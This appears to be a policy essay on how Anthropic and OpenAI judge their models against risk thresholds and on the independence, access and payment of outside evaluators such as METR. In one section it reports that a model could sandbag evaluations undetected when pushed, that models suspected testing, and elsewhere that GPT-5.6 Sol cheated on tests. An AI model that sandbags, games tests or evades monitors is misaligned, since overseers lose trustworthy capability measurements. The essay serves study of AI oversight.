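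In the most thorough outside review of one of these verdicts, METR also pointed out that Anthropic had overlooked a middle possibility, in which AI speeds up research substantially without fully automating it. METR found that Anthropic's conclusion was right but that Anthropic hadn't shown it to be right. Based on Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field.

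In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. Its research had become significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Webull reports that Anthropic lowered its confidence in the rating because its most concrete tests were saturating. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's close reading on ai.rud.is, says the rating holds "with noticeably less conviction".

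In September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 carried a low risk because the model was still well below the company's human researchers and engineers, and because its effect on the pace of research was "in line with current trends". These reasons match the two ways of crossing the threshold, which are replacing the researchers and doubling the pace of progress. The second reason is weaker than it looks because current trends already include a lot of help from AI, while part of the threshold depends on how fast progress would be without much of that help. A steady trend shows that nothing has suddenly accelerated, but not how much of the progress comes from AI. Anthropic added that METR's tests had produced consistent findings.

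Anthropic became less reassuring in an amended prospectus for its share sale, filed on 2 November. It wrote that it could soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress, according to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). It based this on internal estimates and on what it expects from future models, not on its current models.

The prospectus also warns that the data Anthropic uses to judge the pace arrive late, so the company might not recognise a large acceleration until after it has happened. Even a short delay could matter a great deal this close to the threshold. Suppose AI makes research 1.5 times as fast, and this factor grows by 10% a month. After three months the factor would be about 2.0, but a company basing its verdict on three-month-old data would still see 1.5.

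Some of the most dramatic numbers in the prospectus are weak evidence of whether the threshold has been reached. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the daily amount of code per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 average, and that Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributions in September. But 45 times as much code doesn't make research 45 times faster, since much of that code may be trivial and experiments still have to wait for computers.

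Anthropic has reasons to tell investors that Claude greatly speeds up its work, and to tell its safety reviewers that the speed-up is below the twofold threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that having AI build better AI is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. The company told investors that its use of Claude was "continuously accelerating our pace of development". That can be true even if the threshold hasn't been reached, since "significantly faster" and "not yet twice as fast" are compatible. But if Anthropic's next verdict depends on whether the speed-up is 1.9 or 2.1, it will have to estimate a number in which it has a large stake, using tests that no longer distinguish between its models.

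Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 about a week after the filing. In a section of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* whose heading begins "We Are Being Gaslit Here", Mowshowitz (2026) objected to the company's account of automated research.

### Why OpenAI found Astra Critical

OpenAI published more of its reasoning for Astra than it had for o3. It began with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in its training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Researchers had disclosed those flaws only between June and August 2026. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version.

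OpenAI then had experts test Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on a computer when someone opened a web page. It also found a way to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system.

These results are alarming, but they don't quite prove that the model meets the threshold. A model can reach Critical by developing working exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. OpenAI described success against one browser and one operating system, and it didn't say how much the experts had helped. A model can also reach Critical by carrying out a whole new attack strategy from a high-level goal, but the announcement doesn't describe such an operation. OpenAI wrote that its investigation "all together"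 had led it to the conclusion.

OpenAI's committee could have avoided the Critical label by arguing that two systems aren't "many". It didn't, so holistic judgement made the verdict stricter than a literal reading required. With o3, OpenAI had scores at or above expert level on most of its biology tests and used the same kind of judgement to place the model below the threshold. The biology scores were weaker evidence because they came from answering questions, not making a weapon, while the browser results came from attacking a browser. OpenAI hasn't explained how strong the evidence has to be in either field.

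### Low scores from models that might not be trying

Another advantage of OpenAI's verdict on Astra is that it rests on things the model did. Nobody can explain away a working attack by saying the model wasn't trying. A low score is weaker evidence because the model might be sandbagging, a possibility that has become harder to dismiss.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published alongside its Astra model, reported that Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without its monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed Astra to evade the monitors in these experiments, so the results show that it can hide its ability, but not that it does so unprompted. In other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions.

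Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted twin, Fable 5.2, were more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the company thinks this makes it harder to predict how the models will behave in real use. Suspecting a test isn't the same as sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on it, and these findings don't show that any particular verdict was wrong. But they do mean that a company that wants to rule out a danger now has to show that the model was trying, as well as report its score.

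### Verdicts that cost the company something

Companies do not always conclude that their models are safe, though they would presumably prefer to. Anthropic turned on its stricter biological safeguards, known as ASL-3, in May 2025. OpenAI has treated a series of models as High in cybersecurity, beginning with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It also delayed parts of Astra's training and release in August.

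These cases rule out the most cynical theory, but not a milder bias. In each case the company had safeguards it considered good enough and still sold the model, so the verdict meant only extra spending, more work for staff and some annoyed customers. The real test would be a verdict that required safeguards the company couldn't build, and none of these did. Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside Anthropic was about that situation.

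The timing is also ambiguous. In the same post, OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The company may have prepared well and finished both pieces of work together. But outsiders would see the same announcement from a company that had put off a definite finding until it could comply with the consequences.

The warning on 7 August is better evidence of good faith. OpenAI's test results were only a few days old, and it published its conclusion the day after reaching it. It could easily have spent another month on evaluations before telling anyone.

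### Treating a model as dangerous without finding that it is

OpenAI's August warning and Anthropic's 2025 decision were both precautionary. A company makes a precautionary designation when it can't show that a model is below a threshold, so it treats the model as over the threshold without claiming to have found the dangerous ability.

Adding safeguards without waiting for proof can be a sensible way to handle weak tests. A definite finding may take months of laboratory work, and waiting for it leaves the public unprotected in the meantime. If Anthropic had required proof before adding its 2025 safeguards, it would have sold the model without them for more than nine months.

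The criticism is that the company never has to say what its model can do. "We can't rule it out" is almost impossible to refute, because the company can say it was being careful if the model later proves harmless, or that it warned everyone if the model proves dangerous. Readers don't learn whether the chance of danger was 5% or 90%, or which test result would show whether the model is dangerous. The company also has less reason to pay for further tests once the safeguards are in place, though Anthropic did run a randomised trial.

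A company that says only that a model may have reached the first level hasn't told anyone how close the model is to the second. This hardly matters for the first level's safeguards, which apply anyway. But governments and other companies might want to prepare for the second level, and they need an estimate of how far away it is.

A company can also adopt part of a precaution, as Anthropic did when it promised sabotage reports for models beyond Claude Opus 4.5. SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026) quotes the company as saying it knew those models would be close to its threshold for autonomous AI research. The promise gave outsiders useful information sooner than the policy required. It also let Anthropic do much of what the threshold required without finding that a model had crossed it. The company removed that threshold soon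 afterwards and never had to decide whether its next model could do the job of a junior researcher.

A company can follow a precautionary verdict with a definite one. OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a definite finding on Astra in 25 days. That finding came from cyber tests, which are much faster than biology trials, so a company couldn't always reach one as quickly. But it could say when it expects to have an answer and what evidence it is waiting for.

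Companies also choose where to be cautious. OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex a precautionary designation for its cyber ability but not for its autonomy, so one such designation doesn't show that a company is cautious in general.

### Whether an alarming verdict is good advertising

The assumption so far, that a company would prefer to find its model safe, may be wrong for cybersecurity, where the dangerous skill and the product are nearly the same thing. A model that finds unknown flaws in a browser is worth a lot of money to the people who have to fix them.

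A warning in a launch announcement can easily turn into a sales pitch. In its launch announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 has "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world", one paragraph after warning that people could misuse such capabilities to cause serious damage. A reader could take either statement as the main message. OpenAI similarly introduced Astra as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed, and in the next sentence as its first to reach the Critical level.

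If an alarming cyber verdict attracts customers and investors, OpenAI wasn't simply acting against its own interest when it declared Astra Critical, so the declaration is weaker evidence that companies judge their models fairly. The company could be biased towards exaggerating both how powerful the model is and how well the safeguards work.

Advertising is a poor explanation for the whole record. OpenAI could have publicized a perfect benchmark score without using the word "Critical", and it would have avoided the stricter controls that come with that label. The safeguards also inconvenience customers. Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks, a restriction that a company seeking only publicity would be unlikely to choose. Anthropic has worked to reduce the number of blocks, which fell by about 55% overall compared with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security.

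The advertising theory also fits biology much less well than cybersecurity. Few customers will pay more for a model because it might help a novice make a weapon. If publicity drove the verdicts, companies would be quicker to find danger in cybersecurity than in biology, but the first verdict that placed a burden on Anthropic was about biology.

Some disclosures have no advertising value. Anthropic revealed in its August Risk Report that it had failed to notice a gap in its biological filters for eleven months, as ai.rud.is describes. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the Risk Reports, wrote that Anthropic was revealing alarming information it didn't have to disclose, and that his opinion of the company had moderately improved, provided it wasn't leaving out the worst. OpenAI admitted in its safety overview that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

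## Whether outsiders could choose and judge better

Developers argue that they should choose the tests and judge the results because outsiders lack the skill and the access. The best test of that argument so far is a study by METR, which had much of the access that outsiders usually lack. In August 2026 Anthropic judged that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. METR then spent eleven weeks going through the company's internal data and reached a less reassuring conclusion.

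### A second opinion on automated research

Anthropic's August Risk Report covered the models it had on 15 July. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic had invited METR to look into its claim that these models hadn't crossed its "early warning threshold". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold by that date.

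METR had test scores for every model Anthropic had built, including three unreleased ones stronger than any public model. It also had data on training and interviewed the people building the models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimated overall that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, though the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

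METR could hardly have found the lasting acceleration from outside. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at public models can argue that there was one jump and no lasting change of pace, but the unreleased models rule that out. He adds that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

METR could interpret the data once it had them, though developers are right that access matters a great deal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

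Even with good data, the conclusion depends on how people interpret the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. But one of Anthropic's conditions is that progress be twice as fast as it would be without much help from AI. Suppose progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the gain. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI makes research about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2), which is below the threshold. If progress has tripled, the result is about 2.1, which is above it. The calculation is rough, but METR's range includes both results.

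METR's answer also came late. METR published it on 5 November, almost four months after the date the Risk Report covered, and by then Anthropic had finished training two more models. An outside review on this timetable can correct the record and improve the next assessment, but it can't stop a company from going ahead with a model it has misjudged.

### Where outsiders lacked the means

Outsiders have also caught smaller things, which shows that they can improve a company's assessment as well as grade it. SecureBio's harder virology test revealed an improvement in o3 that OpenAI's version did not show, and METR noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a no. METR then published two versions of its review, one of the report it had received and one that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

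METR tried but couldn't get a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. More skill might not have helped, because testers inside a company face the same problem. The weakness of current evaluation methods also limits developers' conclusions as much as outsiders'. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that results get less accurate as systems become more complex.

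Outsiders also need permission to test most of the strongest models before release. METR lists 15 evaluations on its website, and companies took part in 12 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, outsiders have to ask the developer for early access or for a version that doesn't refuse requests.

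Even when companies allow outside testing, they often give evaluators little time. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days to test Astra's biological abilities before its release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, then got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, and he expects this to get worse.

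A company that gives SecureBio four days to test a model can't fairly cite the thin results as proof that outsiders are less capable. The developers' argument from expertise is partly circular, because one of the main things outsiders lack is testing time, which the developers control.

### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays

American law doesn't require a company to give outside evaluators access to its models, so the company can set the terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator can refuse the terms, but the company can then release the model without the evaluation.

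Payment is the most obvious conflict of interest. In September 2026 Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to put evaluators inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and Anthropic funds Accenture's part directly. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic said the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

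On the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter calling for "meaningfully independent" embedded evaluators. They wanted evaluators that AI companies don't own or govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and whose pay doesn't depend on what they find. Accenture seems to fail the second condition, because it also works with another part of Anthropic to get businesses to adopt its AI tools. Accenture is probably too large to depend on the evaluation fees, but an alarming finding about Claude could hurt that other work. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this.

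METR avoids the problem of fees by taking no payment from AI companies. But companies give it access to unreleased models and free use of their products, and METR has disclosed that this encourages "a cordial relationship" with them. It has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that people directly involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

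These ties are hard to avoid. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, estimates that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked in nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers. Barring everyone with a friend at an AI company might leave very few people who could do the work.

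METR's record counts somewhat in its favour. It has twice told Anthropic publicly that the company hadn't made its case. But it agreed both times that the risk was low, so nobody has yet seen what happens when METR concludes that a model is too dangerous to keep using.

### What evaluators disclose about themselves

Readers can allow for a conflict of interest only if they know about it. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier models that developers and outsiders published between 2023 and early 2025. For each kind of information, a report got 0 if it gave none, 1 if it gave a minimum and 2 if it was thorough.

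| What readers need to know | Average score, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Who they were | 0.75 |
| What access, time and money they had | 0.35 |
| How someone chose and paid them | 0.15 |

Seventeen of the 20 reports gave no information on how the evaluators were chosen or paid, including all seven by outside bodies (METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute). Thirteen gave none on access or resources. A reader of a typical report could learn that a model had failed a hacking test, but not how long the testers had spent on it.

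Staufer and colleagues scored each report on what it disclosed rather than on the quality of the testing, and they chose which reports to score. Some evaluators have since become more open. The public knows about SecureBio's four days because SecureBio filled in a disclosure under AEF-1, which also covers conflicts of interest. But AEF-1 is voluntary, and Conrad Stosz, who chairs the evaluators' industry group, still called transparency "quite poor overall" in September 2026.

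### When Anthropic needs an outside review

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only for heavily redacted Risk Reports on highly capable models, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request others. Since April 2026, Anthropic has needed the trust's approval for the reviewers it selects.

The condition about highly capable models depends on the same research threshold that METR and Anthropic disagree about. Anthropic says its models haven't reached it, so its reviews so far appear to have been voluntary. If METR's less reassuring reading is right, reviews may already have been required.

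The terms have varied a lot from one review to the next. For the February 2026 Risk Report, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Three arrangements from the autumn differ even more:

| METR's work | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text |
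|---|---|---|
| Review of the August report's section on misalignment, published 20 October | Only Anthropic's internal version of the report | Block or redact any of it |
| Study of research acceleration, published 5 November | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Redact anything non-public, though METR could say that it had |
| Embedded team, announced 15 October | Internal tools and systems much like those of Anthropic's own risk staff | Make limited redactions |

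In the first case Anthropic had a complete veto and didn't use it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, write that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their own conclusions. Readers who believe them can still find the arrangement unsatisfactory, because if Anthropic had used the veto, there might have been no published review. The published reviews therefore can't show how a company behaves when it strongly dislikes one.

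In the second case, Anthropic had less power but used it heavily. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was withholding confidential information that could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to achieve it and make the danger worse.

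His reason is good, and METR could still state its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. But the public now has to rely on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, and it can't check either. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. A second reviewer with the same access would help more here than a longer public report.

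### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Dario Amodei promised in September 2026 that Anthropic would take in embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would give outsiders similar access. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic explains that such evaluators can watch a model as it is trained, follow the decisions about it and talk to staff directly. That would address the main weakness of a review that starts after the company has written its report.

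CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that by 15 October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to Anthropic's internal systems. METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only certain things, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it was also working with SecureBio and Accenture and was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

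OpenAI followed in November with its four external evaluators. By early December, neither company had given outsiders any say in whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic wrote in its Accenture announcement that it remains responsible for the safety of its models.

It is too early to tell how well this works. METR's study of research acceleration began before the embedded team existed and was separate from it. Anthropic also concedes there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The companies can end the arrangement whenever they want, which is presumably one reason Amodei now wants a law on it.

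Working inside a company could also change the evaluators. Six people who share an office with Anthropic's staff will learn things that no visitor would, but they will probably also come to like some of the people whose work they assess. Bank regulators have the same worry about examiners stationed inside large banks, but they can rotate their staff. METR would find rotation harder because its team is small.

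### What companies do with outside findings

Even a skilled, independent evaluator may have no effect on what a company does. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is the most systematic attempt to find out whether companies act on outsiders' findings. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

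They identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in those reports. They classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a credible hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the authors' criteria for significant risk. They then looked for a public response to each one. A response counted only if the company described a specific measure in proportion to the problem, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and said that the finding had prompted it.

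They found no such response to 154 of the 179, or 86%. Governments did little more. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some documented way, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% includes any flaws that companies fixed without crediting the person who found them, so it isn't the share of dangers they ignored. Companies have reasons to fix flaws quietly, since a detailed account of a fix can help attackers and admitting a flaw can invite lawsuits. The study also can't include problems that an evaluator reported privately and the company fixed before anyone published them. But even if companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems counted as having no response, they would have left 43% of the significant problems unaddressed.

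The result is better evidence about accountability than about safety. In most cases an outsider who reports a significant problem can't find out from public documents what the company did about it. The paper contrasts this with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, where oversight bodies have formal procedures for getting access, demanding a response and checking the fix. Requiring a company to answer each significant finding in writing would take little effort, and the company could give sensitive details only to a regulator.

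### When factories stopped choosing their own auditors

Nobody has run an experiment on how AI companies choose their evaluators, but economists have run one on factories and their pollution auditors (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). The Indian state of Gujarat required many polluting factories to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report the readings to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

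The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants over two years. Half of the plants, picked at random, carried on as before. For the other half, the researchers changed several things at once:

- they assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- separate technicians went back and repeated a random sample of the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

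Under the old system, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. For particulates, a common kind of air pollution, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, but the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference didn't come from hiring better people.

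The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Honest reports mattered because the regulator could punish plants that far exceeded the limits.

The auditors in Gujarat had the skill to take correct readings but no reason to report them, since a plant that disliked its results could hire someone else the next year. AI companies choose their evaluators in much the same way, and a company can drop one by inviting another to test its next model. The Gujarat result suggests that as long as companies can do this, an evaluator's skill and good reputation aren't enough to ensure accurate reports.

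But the parallel with Gujarat is weak in several places. A technician can check a pollution reading by measuring the same chimney again. A second team could likewise repeat a sample of an AI evaluator's tests and confirm the scores, but whether those scores mean a novice could build a weapon would still be a matter of judgement. Gujarat also had enough similar auditors to assign them by lottery. There are only a few dozen AI evaluators worldwide, each with its own specialism, so a lottery might assign a hacking team to run virology tests.

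The problem may also be smaller in AI. Many of Gujarat's auditors reported false numbers, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do this. AI evaluators sign their work, several publish it in full, and METR takes no fee that a company could withhold. So the same reform would probably improve AI evaluation less. It would have to cover access to models as well as money, because a company that can't stop an evaluator's pay can still refuse to let it test the next model.

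The experiment also can't show which of the four changes accounted for most of the effect. If it was the repeat measurements, AI companies could keep choosing their evaluators as long as someone else checked a sample of the results, but if it was random assignment, those checks wouldn't be enough.

### What outsiders could take over now

Outsiders can already write the tests. OpenAI used SecureBio's virology questions for o3, and a public body could commission and update such tests without any company's permission. Outsiders can also check a company's reasoning if they see the full report, as METR has shown several times. And they can run tests on a finished model if the company gives them a version that rarely refuses and enough time, closer to 20 business days than to four.

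Outsiders can also give a second verdict, at least on AI research and probably on biology and hacking. They wouldn't have to be better than the company's staff, as long as they were competent and had no stake in the answer, and the company had to respond publicly when they disagreed. Giving them power over a release is a bigger step, because someone would also have to pay for the delays and answer for the mistakes.

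Some of the work still needs company staff, who test half-trained models at short notice, secure the versions that don't refuse requests, and know when a low score came from a broken tool. Embedded evaluators could watch this work and ask staff to rerun a test, but they couldn't do all of it without effectively becoming employees.

The most immediate limit on outside evaluation is the number of evaluators. A team that spends 20 business days on each model can evaluate about twelve models a year if it does nothing else. Three companies that each released a model every two months would produce eighteen. Until there are more evaluators, outsiders would have to choose which models to evaluate fully, and they would do better to make that choice themselves than to leave it to the companies.
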